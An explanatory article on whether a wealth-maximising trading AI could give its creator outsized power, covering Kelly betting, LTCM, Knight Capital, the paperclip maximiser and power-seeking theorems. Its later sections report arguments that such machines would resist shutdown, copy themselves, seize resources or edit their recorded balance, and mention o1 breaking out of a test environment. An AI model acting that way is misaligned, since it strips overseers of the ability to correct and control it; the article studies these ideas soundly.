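# Can a narrow trading AI told only to maximise wealth give its creator outsized power?

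## What is a narrow trading AI, and what would outsized power mean?

A narrow trading AI is a computer system that buys and sells financial assets, such as shares, bonds and currencies, and can do nothing else. It is called narrow in contrast to general AI, a system that can plan and act across most of the domains in which people work. Its builders set it to maximise some quantity, called its objective function. In the simplest case, that quantity is wealth, meaning the value of the account it trades. The profits go to the system's creator, the person or firm that owns and runs it. Economists and AI safety researchers have both touched on whether such a system could give its creator unusual power over other people, usually while studying something else.

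Computers already do much of the world's trading. In 2019, The Economist's *The rise of the financial machines* reported that funds in which computers follow rules written by people made up 35% of America's stockmarket and 60% of its trading. Newer programs were also writing their own investment rules, which the people running them only partly understood.

### How a trading system works

*From Deep Learning to LLMs*, a survey of AI in investment by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), divides investing into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution. A monitoring module feeds the results back to the earlier stages.

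Suppose the account holds $10,000, and an airline's shares trade at $50. The system collects past prices, the airline's financial statements and news stories, cleans them into a uniform format, and passes them to a model. Say the model forecasts that the shares will do 1% better than the market over the coming week. The system then decides how much to stake. Cao and colleagues describe this step as an optimisation problem, in which the system looks for the best expected return for the risk, within limits on, for example, how much the account's value may swing. The system chooses about $5,000, or 100 shares, and sends an order to an exchange.

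The system then receives a fill, the record of how many shares it actually bought and at what price. Only 40 shares are on offer at $50, so it buys the other 60 at $50.10 each, for a total of $5,006. A week later the price is $51.50, and the system sells all 100 shares for $5,150, which brings the account balance to $10,144. The system takes in the new balance and the result of the forecast as data, and the cycle starts again.

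That one trade illustrates most of the basic vocabulary of trading. The system held a long position, meaning it owned the shares and gained when they rose. Its edge was the expected profit per dollar traded, before trading costs, from knowing something the price did not yet reflect. Here that was one cent on the dollar, or $50 on a $5,000 purchase. The account made $144 because the whole market rose 2% that week and lifted the airline's shares too. About $100 of the gain came from exposure, because anyone with an ordinary basket of shares would have earned the same 2% without any skill. The remaining $44 is alpha, the part of a return left after subtracting what the exposures earned. A single week's alpha may be luck, so nobody can infer an edge from it without seeing many more trades.

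A trader who wants the alpha without the exposure can add a short position: borrow $5,000 worth of a fund that tracks the market, sell it, and buy it back later. In the week just described the short position loses $100, and the account ends $44 ahead. Had the market fallen 4% and the airline 3%, the shares would have lost $156 and the short position would have made $200, which again leaves $44. (Borrowing the fund costs something too, which the example ignores.)

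Liquidity, the ease with which a trader can buy or sell without moving the price, explains the $6 difference between the edge and the alpha. That difference is small on 100 shares, but an order for 100,000 would have to be filled at higher and higher prices, which might use up the whole edge. This is why Cao and colleagues treat splitting large orders into small ones as a separate task, and why market impact, the price movement that a trader's own orders cause, limits how much money a strategy can use.

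Leverage means trading with borrowed money. If the account added $40,000 of borrowed money to the owner's $10,000 and bought $50,000 of the airline's shares, a 3% rise would earn $1,500 before interest and costs, or 15% of the owner's money. A 20% fall would wipe out the $10,000. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) warns that as more capital crowds into one strategy, traders need more leverage to keep up their returns. He had watched this happen as a young trader in the 1990s. The hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates, did well for about four years until the Asian and Russian financial crises brought it close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

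### From narrow to general

Real trading systems vary in how much they decide for themselves. The narrowest follow a fixed rule. The London Review of Books article *How to make money in microseconds* describes one such rule. The combined price changes of Delta and ExxonMobil shares once roughly matched those of Southwest Airlines. Whenever the relation broke down, traders bet that it would return, and they usually won. A program following that rule needs only three prices and some arithmetic. If the businesses change so that the relation no longer holds, the program keeps losing money until somebody switches it off.

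High-frequency algorithms are much faster but not much broader. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, illustrates a typical opportunity with a stock that trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. A program buys in the cheaper market and immediately sells in the more expensive one. (Real gaps are far smaller and close almost immediately.) Other fast programs exploit their competitors. They detect signs that another program is placing a large order in small pieces, and buy the shares ahead of it. The tactic is clever, but the program deals only with prices and orders. Hall remembers racing other traders by hand to respond to American employment figures, and thinks no sensible person would now expect to make money that way.

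A trading program's speed is separate from its choice of investments. A practitioner quoted in Logic, a technology magazine, complains that people use the term "algorithmic finance" too loosely, because some programs pick investments while others only decide whether to make a purchase all at once or in pieces.

Further along the scale are models that learn their own rules from data. XTX Markets, a trading firm based in London, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments. According to its job advertisement *Quantitative Researcher*, the firm trades over $250 billion a day with a little over 300 staff, and over a decade its models have moved from traditional statistics to neural networks. The operation is enormous, but the models' skill is very narrow, and forecasting prices is not yet trading. Hall argues that a simulation of the market becomes a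 trading agent only when it also takes account of its own risk and its own profit and loss, with built-in limits that force it out of losing positions. As he understood it in 2024, firms used deep learning to look for signals and left the trading to simpler, more predictable programs.

Some trading AIs are language-model agents. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, use "agentic" for systems that break a goal into smaller tasks, use outside tools, track their progress and adjust to feedback. Amateurs can now have such agents. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in September that customers of Robinhood, an American brokerage app, would be able to choose between agents based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying* (2026) is one person's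 account of building a system at home. The system reads news, Reddit and Twitter, and a language model estimates the probability of an event and decides whether the market price is wrong. The system then sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, and sends orders to three exchanges around the clock with nobody watching.

An agent like this is not narrow in the strict sense, even if its owner asks it only to trade. The language model inside it can also write software, draft a contract or argue with a stranger by email. Only the tools its owner has connected confine it to trading, and the owner can add more in an afternoon. With an email account, for example, it could start writing to people, whereas XTX's kind of forecasting network couldn't use the account because it can produce only numbers about prices.

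A trading AI can take in many kinds of data and still be narrow. Some funds' models, for example, use satellite pictures of retailers' car parks, but a model that does this may still output only a price. Hua and colleagues found that models with strong general abilities do not reliably trade well in live markets, and that few of the systems they reviewed combined forecasting with portfolio construction, order execution and risk control.

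### What would count as outsized power

Outsized power is the ability to impose decisions on many others, including firms or governments, with little chance that they can refuse or reverse those decisions. Being rich is not enough. Someone with $10 billion can offer to buy a newspaper and can pay for extensive lobbying, but the newspaper's owner can refuse to sell and politicians can still vote against what the lobbyists want.

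Being the largest firm in an industry is not enough for outsized power either, so long as customers can leave. A client who dislikes XTX's prices can trade with a competitor. The position would be different if XTX had no competitors left and the client had to trade.

Finance gives people a more direct route to power than most industries do, because shares carry votes. The Economist worried that if savings flowed to a few big fund managers, those managers would have disproportionate voting power over the economy. But such firms hold shares for years, mostly on behalf of clients, while a program that owns a stock for half a second will seldom be able to vote.

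A creator gaining power is also different from a machine taking control. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, an economist's reply to fears of runaway AI, ends by suggesting that the greater risk may be an old-fashioned one, in which a person builds an AI to acquire power and it succeeds. That AI would be working as intended, whereas if it escaped human control, its creator would lose power along with everyone else.

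### Who has raised the question

The proposal to treat trading as a serious example of AI risk comes from online forums on AI safety. It was a criticism of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that uses up the world's resources because its objective function contains nothing except paperclips. The proposal started from the question of which uses of AI are likely to attract the most advanced systems and are also especially prone to go wrong. Algorithmic trading seemed a more realistic answer than a paperclip factory.

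One objection from other forum members was that the most lucrative trades consist of starting a company around a new product, which a system that can only place orders cannot do. Another was that high-frequency trading leaves no time for heavy computation. This second objection looks weaker because, as someone pointed out in reply, a slow and powerful model can design the fast programs in advance and adjust them in the background.

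Academics and officials approached the subject through market stability. In a talk on trading agents, Michael Wellman (2016), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, discussed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. He also cited a count of 18,520 price jumps and drops in five years that were too quick for any human to respond to. In his speech, Hall considers what might happen if neural networks took over choosing trades. He fears a more brittle market in which the machines all move together, and machines whose incentives conflict with the public good. He stressed that he was describing a possible future and had seen nothing of the kind in the markets of 2024.

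Concentrated wealth comes up less often. The Economist raised it, arguing that performance increasingly depends on data and processing power, which the biggest players can buy. It also gave quantitative investors' reply that rivals soon compete any edge away. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, also raised it at a conference panel in May 2026, published as the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He said AI requires heavy fixed spending on computers and skilled staff, so firms that invest early may gain a lead that keeps others out.

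### Four separate claims

These writers worry about different things, and an argument that starts with one concern can easily end with another. There are at least four different claims.

The mildest claim is that a trading AI can make its creator rich. The relevant evidence includes the profits of automated trading firms and trials in which current models trade real money. Both kinds of evidence need to be adjusted for market exposure first, because doubling an account while the market doubled doesn't demonstrate skill.

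A much larger claim is that the wealth can grow without limit. At 1% a week, $10,000 becomes about $1.8 million after ten years and nearly $10 trillion after forty. Whether the account can keep earning 1% as it gets bigger depends on how steeply market impact rises with the size of an order, how quickly rivals find the same edge, and how much forecasts improve when a firm spends more on them. XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026), a set of slides, reports that larger models and more data do improve price predictions, but that the gains tail off and will squeeze profit margins further. Foucault's point about fixed costs counts in favour of continued growth, because an edge might last in a market with few serious competitors.

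A creator could become the richest person alive without gaining power over others. Whether wealth brings that power depends more on law and politics than on trading. It depends on what a large shareholder can force a company to do, who relies on the trading firm too heavily to walk away, and what a government can forbid, tax or seize.

The last claim is that the machine itself could become dangerous. That depends on what the system can do besides place orders, and what it might learn to do that nobody programmed. Wellman, for instance, worries that trading systems will learn to manipulate markets. The kind of harm also matters, because a program that sets off a crash may ruin thousands of people, including its creator, without giving anyone the power to impose a decision.

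## What does a machine do when it is told only to maximise wealth?

A trading AI has to choose between trades whose outcomes are uncertain, and the instruction to maximise wealth does not specify how to compare them. Depending on how the creator sets it up to compare them, the same machine with the same forecasts may bet its whole account or only a few percent of it.

### Maximising expected wealth

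The most literal reading of this instruction is to maximise expected wealth, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a machine starts with $10,000 and can make even-money bets, which either double the stake or lose it, and suppose it wins 60% of them. Each dollar staked becomes $1.20 on average, so the machine stakes its whole account on every bet. Ten bets multiply its expected wealth by 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, to about $62,000. But the machine has only a 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, chance of winning all ten bets and ending with $10.24 million, and a single loss leaves it with nothing.

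Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives results early over a wire that sometimes transmits the wrong one. Kelly pointed out that betting everything every time would maximise the gambler's expected capital, but the gambler would eventually go broke with probability one.

This machine ruins almost everyone who owns one, but it concentrates wealth very effectively. If 1,000 people each ran it with $10,000, about six would end up with $10.24 million each and the rest would have nothing. The machines are identical, so only luck would determine who the six were.

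### The Kelly criterion

Kelly's alternative was to bet a fixed fraction of the account each time. Call the fraction f and the chance of winning p. A win multiplies the account by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the share of wins settles close to p, and the average growth per bet settles close to

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm comes in because it turns multiplication into addition, and averages of sums are predictable in the long run. Maximising g is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The maximum lies where the gain from staking slightly more on the wins equals the damage on the losses, so that p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly criterion for even-money bets:

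f = 2p − 1

If the machine has a 60% chance of winning each bet, it should stake 20% of its account each time. Six wins and four losses then turn $10,000 into about $12,230, and 60 wins in 100 bets turn the same $10,000 into about $75,000.

Betting more than the Kelly stake increases risk and slows growth. At a stake of about 39%, nearly twice the Kelly stake, growth falls to zero. At 50%, a machine that wins exactly 60 of its 100 bets ends with $334. Before the first bet, its expected final wealth was about $138 million, because a few extraordinarily lucky runs pull the average up.

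Prices usually move in small steps, and a trader can borrow, so markets call for a continuous version of the rule. It uses the excess return, meaning the return above the interest on cash, and the variance, which is the square of the volatility. Growth above the interest rate is roughly leverage × mean excess return − ½ × leverage² × variance, and it peaks at

leverage = mean excess return / variance

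A portfolio with a mean excess return of 5% a year and a volatility of 20% has the highest long-run growth with 1.25 dollars invested for each dollar owned, which is the excess return divided by the variance (0.05/0.04). At twice that, 2.5 dollars, it grows no faster than money earning the risk-free rate.

No staking rule can make up for poor forecasts. Kelly proved that at fair odds, the fastest rate at which a gambler's wealth can grow, measured in doublings per bet, equals the information, in bits, that the gambler receives about each outcome. If the gambler receives no information, the best growth rate is zero.

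### Winning 50.75% of the time

Real edges are much smaller than 60/40. Robert Mercer, who helped run the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, said "we're 100 percent right 50.75 percent of the time" and added that you can make billions that way. Both remarks appear in Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman*, notes on Zuckerman's history of the firm.

If these were even-money bets without trading costs, the Kelly stake would be 1.5% of the account, and the account would grow by about 0.011% per bet. After 10,000 independent bets it would typically have tripled, but there would still be a 23% chance that it had shrunk.

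The weak assumption is that the trades are independent. According to the same notes, Medallion, Renaissance's best-known fund, made 150,000 to 300,000 trades a day. If each were an independent bet of this kind, the fund would have multiplied its money by about 20 million every day. Many trades must therefore be parts of the same position or depend on the same events, and market impact would have stopped such growth in any case.

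Suppose the machine makes 100 of these bets at once and stakes 1.5% of the account on each. If the bets are independent, most of the wins and losses cancel out, leaving a small gain on average. If all 100 depend on one event, the machine has in effect made a single bet of 150% of its account, with a 49.25% chance of losing more than it owns. Even a correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of bets roughly doubles the variance of the total, which is enough to bring growth down to about zero.

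Renaissance evidently sized its trades together, since a senior staff member told Zuckerman that every bet was a function of all the other bets. Other funds have found it hard to keep their bets independent. Multi-strategy hedge funds give money to many separate traders so that their mistakes will not coincide. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that October had been many hedge funds' worst month since the start of the pandemic, after a fall in enthusiasm for AI forced them to sell technology stocks. One trader's bet on copper doesn't offset a colleague's bet on data centres if the price of copper also depends on AI.

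Bets can also depend on each other over time. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, show that when good and bad periods come in long runs, an investor effectively gets fewer independent draws. This makes extreme results more likely, even though the long-run proportion of good periods is the same.

### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011, first published in 1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that a Kelly bettor is virtually certain to finish a long sequence ahead of others, but denied that this makes Kelly's rule best for everybody. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should still bet everything, however long the sequence. After 100 of the 60/40 bets, always betting everything gives an expected wealth of about 83 million times the starting sum, against about 50 times for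 the Kelly bettor. Someone who minds losses more than Kelly's rule implies should stake less than 20%.

Eden and colleagues explain why a longer horizon does not settle the argument. As the number of bets grows, lucky runs become rarer, but the fortunes they produce grow faster than the probability of such runs shrinks. An expected-wealth maximiser therefore optimises for lucky runs that will almost certainly never happen. In their model, it picks the portfolio that Kelly's rule would recommend to someone who overestimated the chance of good luck.

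Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, concedes that Samuelson's points are correct but defends the Kelly rule as useful. He describes a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000, makes 700 bets at odds from even money to 5–1, and gains an average of 14 cents per dollar bet. Over 1,000 runs, the median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269, and 166 had more than $100,000. The unluckiest had $18. Bettors who staked half the Kelly amount finished with a median of $8,043, and only one passed $100,000. However, 954 of them made a profit, compared with 870 of the full-Kelly bettors.

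Another reply, from *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, is that the logarithm measures how fast one account grows over time when gains and losses multiply, and has nothing to do with taste. On this view the right objective depends on how winnings accumulate. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices came close to maximising log wealth when gains multiplied, and expected wealth when gains added up. Kelly had made a similar point with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximise his expected winnings, and so should a machine whose creator withdraws the profits every evening and gives it the same small stake every morning.

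The second reply explains why log wealth suits a machine that reinvests, but it doesn't refute Samuelson. A creator with one lifetime may still care more about a small chance of an enormous fortune than about typical growth, and one who wants power might well do so. If nothing less than a trillion dollars would buy the influence they want, a Kelly machine is too cautious for them.

A paper on information theory, *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting*, arranges these attitudes along a single scale, from caring only about the worst case to caring only about the best. Suppose horse A has a 60% chance of winning, B 30% and C 10%, and that a winning dollar returns $2, $3 and $6 respectively. A machine with $100 would bet as follows:

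| What the machine maximises | Stakes on A, B and C | Account if A, B or C wins |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case wealth | $50, $33.33, $16.67 | $100, $100, $100 |
| Expected log wealth | $60, $30, $10 | $120, $90, $60 |
| Expected wealth | $100, $0, $0 | $200, $0, $0 |
| Best-case wealth | $0, $0, $100 | $0, $0, $600 |

### What else the instruction leaves open

The creator has to decide how long the machine has and how much risk of ruin is acceptable. Kelly compared gamblers who never stop playing, which is little help to a creator who needs the money by a fixed date. Under the continuous rule, and with perfectly accurate forecasts, a full-Kelly account has a 50% chance of falling to half its starting value at some point, and a half-Kelly account has a 12.5% chance.

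What the machine does also depends on whose wealth it is told to maximise. Suppose a manager runs a $100 million fund for clients, keeps 20% of any profit and bears none of the losses. An even-money bet of $50 million with a 45% chance of winning would cost the clients $9.5 million on average, after fees, and earn the manager $4.5 million. A machine that maximises the manager's wealth would take the bet, and one that maximises the clients' wealth would refuse it.

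The machine's behaviour also depends on how its creator measures wealth. If only the profits on completed trades count, the machine can sell whatever has risen and hold on to whatever has fallen. Its record will then show only profits, even as the account loses value. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of an objective without achieving what was intended. The instruction to maximise wealth also doesn't require the machine to obey the law, so it doesn't rule out the market manipulation that worries Wellman.

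Hidden tail risk, the small chance of a huge loss, is harder to notice. Eden and colleagues describe an asset with a 95% chance of gaining 10% in each period and a 5% chance of losing 80%. If a period is a month, the asset has a 54% chance of going a whole year without a loss, which would turn $10,000 into about $31,000. A loss in the following month would reduce that to about $6,300. Rarer disasters can go unnoticed for much longer. Newfound Research, an asset manager, considers a strategy with a 1-in-200 chance of losing 95% of an investor's wealth. An investor who runs that risk once a month has an even chance of avoiding the loss for more than eleven years.

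A machine can end up with a strategy that hides its risk without any intention to deceive. For example, it might sell insurance against a market crash. If it learns from years without a crash, the premiums look like profit without risk, and a larger position looks even better. The strategy may even lose money on average once crashes are counted. A creator who rewards steady monthly profits will favour this machine over one whose uneven results make its risks easier to see.

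### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund LTCM, which people ran with the help of mathematical models, sought small, steady gains and borrowed heavily to magnify them. Its typical trade was to buy one security, short a similar but more expensive one, and wait for the prices to converge. By the end of 1997 it had about $30 of debt for every dollar of its own capital. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, give its returns as 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997.

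LTCM then returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion in the fund, and kept its trading positions as large as before. This makes sense if the objective is return on capital, because the same profit on less capital is a higher return. A US government working group examined the case in a 1999 report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (published by the CFTC). It concluded that wanting to maximise returns and fees per dollar of capital had given the managers a reason to increase leverage, and that no investor or lender had effectively restrained them.

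On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on its debt. Frightened investors everywhere moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, and the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow grew wider. The fund had over $125 billion of assets and leverage above 25 to 1, so a 4% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out its capital. It lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital, in August alone. The fund had spread its trades across many countries and markets, but most of them were versions of the same bet. Its positions were also too large to sell quickly in a falling market.

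The continuous Kelly formula shows how little error such a strategy can tolerate. If a trade has a mean excess return of 5% and a volatility of 5%, the recommended leverage is 20. If the true volatility is about 7%, that leverage is twice what it should be and the growth disappears. LTCM had expertise in these matters. Its board included Robert Merton, who at 25 had worked out a rule for how much of one's wealth to put into a risky portfolio (Elm Wealth, 2017).

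On 23 September, fourteen banks and brokerage firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into LTCM in exchange for 90% of the fund. According to Fleming and Liu, the partners had to keep running it on limited salaries, without bonuses, under an oversight committee of their creditors. The fund had borrowed so much that its lenders gained power over its creators.

A machine can avoid LTCM's mistake if people build caution into it. Renaissance's staff took the collapse as a reason not to trust their models too much, and their system tended to cut its positions automatically when a strategy stopped working or markets became more volatile.

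### Knight Capital

A well-chosen objective does not prevent harm if the software that places the orders is faulty. Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

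Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened, customers' orders activated the old code on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted.

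In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions. It lost more than $460 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy.

Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff did not usually read such messages and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old code on those as well. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the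 orders.

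## Does the paperclip thought experiment apply to a machine that can only trade?

The paperclip maximiser story is a warning about simple objectives, and "maximise wealth" is about as simple as "maximise paperclips". But the machine in the story can do almost anything, whereas a narrow trading AI can only trade.

### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. The machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Well-meaning programmers could cause this by making a mistake when designing the machine's goals.

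Bostrom left narrow systems out of his argument, though he thought machines with superhuman ability in a single domain were worth exploring. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence by his definition because it was good only at chess.

In Bostrom's book Superintelligence (2014), the machine only manages production in a factory, but it still converts the Earth into paperclips. Bostrom also argues that limiting the goal may not prevent this. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips might then use the world's resources to count them again and again, because it could never be completely certain it had made the right number.

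Bostrom calls the reasoning behind the story instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same few instrumental ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources. He applied this even to a machine that only calculates the digits of pi, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*. Such a machine would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources, and people could threaten it and are made of matter it could use.

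The case closest to a trading machine is a chess-playing robot. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that unless its designers are very careful, such a robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He says it will also break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. The argument doesn't depend on chess, so a robot built to collect dollars would have the same reasons to do these things, and it would also have money to buy computers.

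Applied to a trading machine, the argument has five premises:

- The machine's goal has no limit, so more wealth is always better.
- Outside resources, such as computers or influence over people, would help it to get more.
- The machine can work this out and plan how to acquire them.
- It can carry out the plan.
- Nobody can stop it.

### Narrow goals and narrow abilities

A wealth maximiser easily satisfies the premises about goals and resources. Wealth has no natural maximum, and the machine would trade more profitably if it had faster computers or if a chief executive told it about takeovers in advance.

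It is much less clear that a trading machine could plan to acquire such things. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, replies to Omohundro that programmers define a chess program's goal only in terms of the game. More computing power lets the program examine more chess moves, but it will never consider poisoning its opponent, because that is not one of the moves it searches. By the same reasoning, a trading program that chooses between buying, selling and waiting will not consider bribing a chief executive, however profitable the bribe would be.

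Omohundro could accept all of this, because he was describing a different machine. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve its goal. His robot and the paperclip maximiser both have a narrow goal but a general ability, whereas a chess program's ability is also narrow. The blog post concedes that a wider range of actions would make a difference, and that people who teach chess to a military drone that can kill should not be surprised if it kills its opponent.

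A trading system would need at least four things before it sought resources outside the market. One is a model of the world beyond prices. A network that forecasts share prices from satellite pictures of car parks may have learned that full car parks tend to precede good company results, but it has not learned that car parks have owners or that its own computer can be unplugged.

The system would also need to be able to do more than place trades. Even if it had somehow worked out whom to bribe, it could not bribe them if it could only send instructions to buy and sell shares.

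A trading machine would need to plan a long way ahead to seek outside resources, because they usually cost money at first. Suppose a system has $10 million, earns 10% a year, and could spend $1 million on computers that would raise its return to 12%. After five years it would have $16.1 million without the computers and $15.9 million with them. The purchase pays off only in the sixth year, so a system that maximises its wealth a week ahead, or even five years ahead, would not buy them.

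Finally, its objective would have to concern the world and not just a score. Omohundro considers a chess robot whose objective is to maximise an internal counter of games won. The robot can raise the counter without playing chess. Likewise, a trading system that maximises the balance recorded in a database could do best by editing the database, which takes no factories or armies. However, it might then have a reason to stop anyone from correcting the entry.

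Many trading models do not even pursue a score. During training, a separate program adjusts a forecasting network to reduce its errors. Once training ends, the network only turns prices into forecasts.

A trading agent built on a language model is closer to Omohundro's robot. It has information about data centres, bribes and off switches, it can write a plan that covers several years, and its owner can connect it to email. But it may lack a lasting goal of its own. It pursues wealth because it was instructed to, and its training has also given it other tendencies, such as declining to help with crimes.

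Whether anyone could stop a trading machine depends partly on speed. Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that did nothing to resist them. But a trading machine needs brokers to lend it money and exchanges to accept its orders. Either can cut it off, and a machine that can only place orders has no way to prevent this.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the arguments that Bostrom and Omohundro made in words. It models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state it visits. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always takes the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

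They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted optimally. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward in the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer influence it. The formula averages over the possible reward functions. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

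Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If it could choose among nine states, its power would be 9/10.

Turner and colleagues' theorems show that, in many environments, optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The proof swaps rewards between states. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of another state where the agent could stay makes that other state better than shutdown. Among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, those that favour shutdown therefore cannot be in the majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli,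 2022) gives a stronger result for a small example in which the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. In that example, at least three quarters of the assignments make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

These results do not show that real machines will try to take over. Turner and colleagues cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents following such policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power from anyone else. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

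The theorems' implications for a trading machine depend on which states its model contains. If the states consist only of prices and holdings, keeping options open means holding cash or shares that it can sell quickly, and avoiding assets that it cannot sell for ten years. This is ordinary prudence, and LTCM exercised too little of it. In that case, the machine has no reason to avoid its off switch, because nothing in its model corresponds to the switch. If the model does include the switch, the machine has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it earns nothing while it is off. The theorems add little here, since counting reward functions is most useful when an agent's goal is unknown, and this machine's goal is to maximise wealth.

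### Objections from philosophers

Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not trying to become one, because it would take time he values more and he might well fail. Whether a machine would pursue resources also depends on what it would have to give up, how likely it is to fail and what else it could do. If its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

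The point about time applies less to a wealth maximiser, which has no other use for its time, but the chance of failure still matters. Suppose a machine will have $100 million if it keeps trading. If it instead tries to take over a rival's computers, it has a 10% chance of ending up with $500 million and a 90% chance that its owner discovers the attempt and it ends up with nothing. The attempt yields $50 million on average, so even a machine that gives no weight to ethics would keep trading. A machine that maximises log wealth, as Kelly's rule does, would keep trading even if the attempt had a 99% chance of success, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

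Gallow also works out what a rational agent would tend to do if chance alone determined its desires. It would tend to leave less to chance, give itself more choices later and, in many situations, preserve its desires. He finds no general tendency to seek resources, or even to survive. For example, suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing can lead to more choices later, so other things being equal the agent is more likely to play.

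Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not even require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a creator would have less reason to expect a machine to resist being switched from maximising expected wealth to maximising log wealth.

A machine could also seek some power without trying to take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that most people pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would seek that much control, and he finds that the theorems do not show this.

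Thorstad tests their reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the logic of the theorems most agents would go there, and engineers could easily make dangerous machines harmless. A sophisticated agent might instead treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But then the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

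He also doubts that counting reward functions tells us much about real machines, since training does not select goals at random. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model may answer a question well and still behave badly during a task. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The creator of a trading machine also deliberately chooses wealth as its goal, and extra resources are especially useful for that goal.

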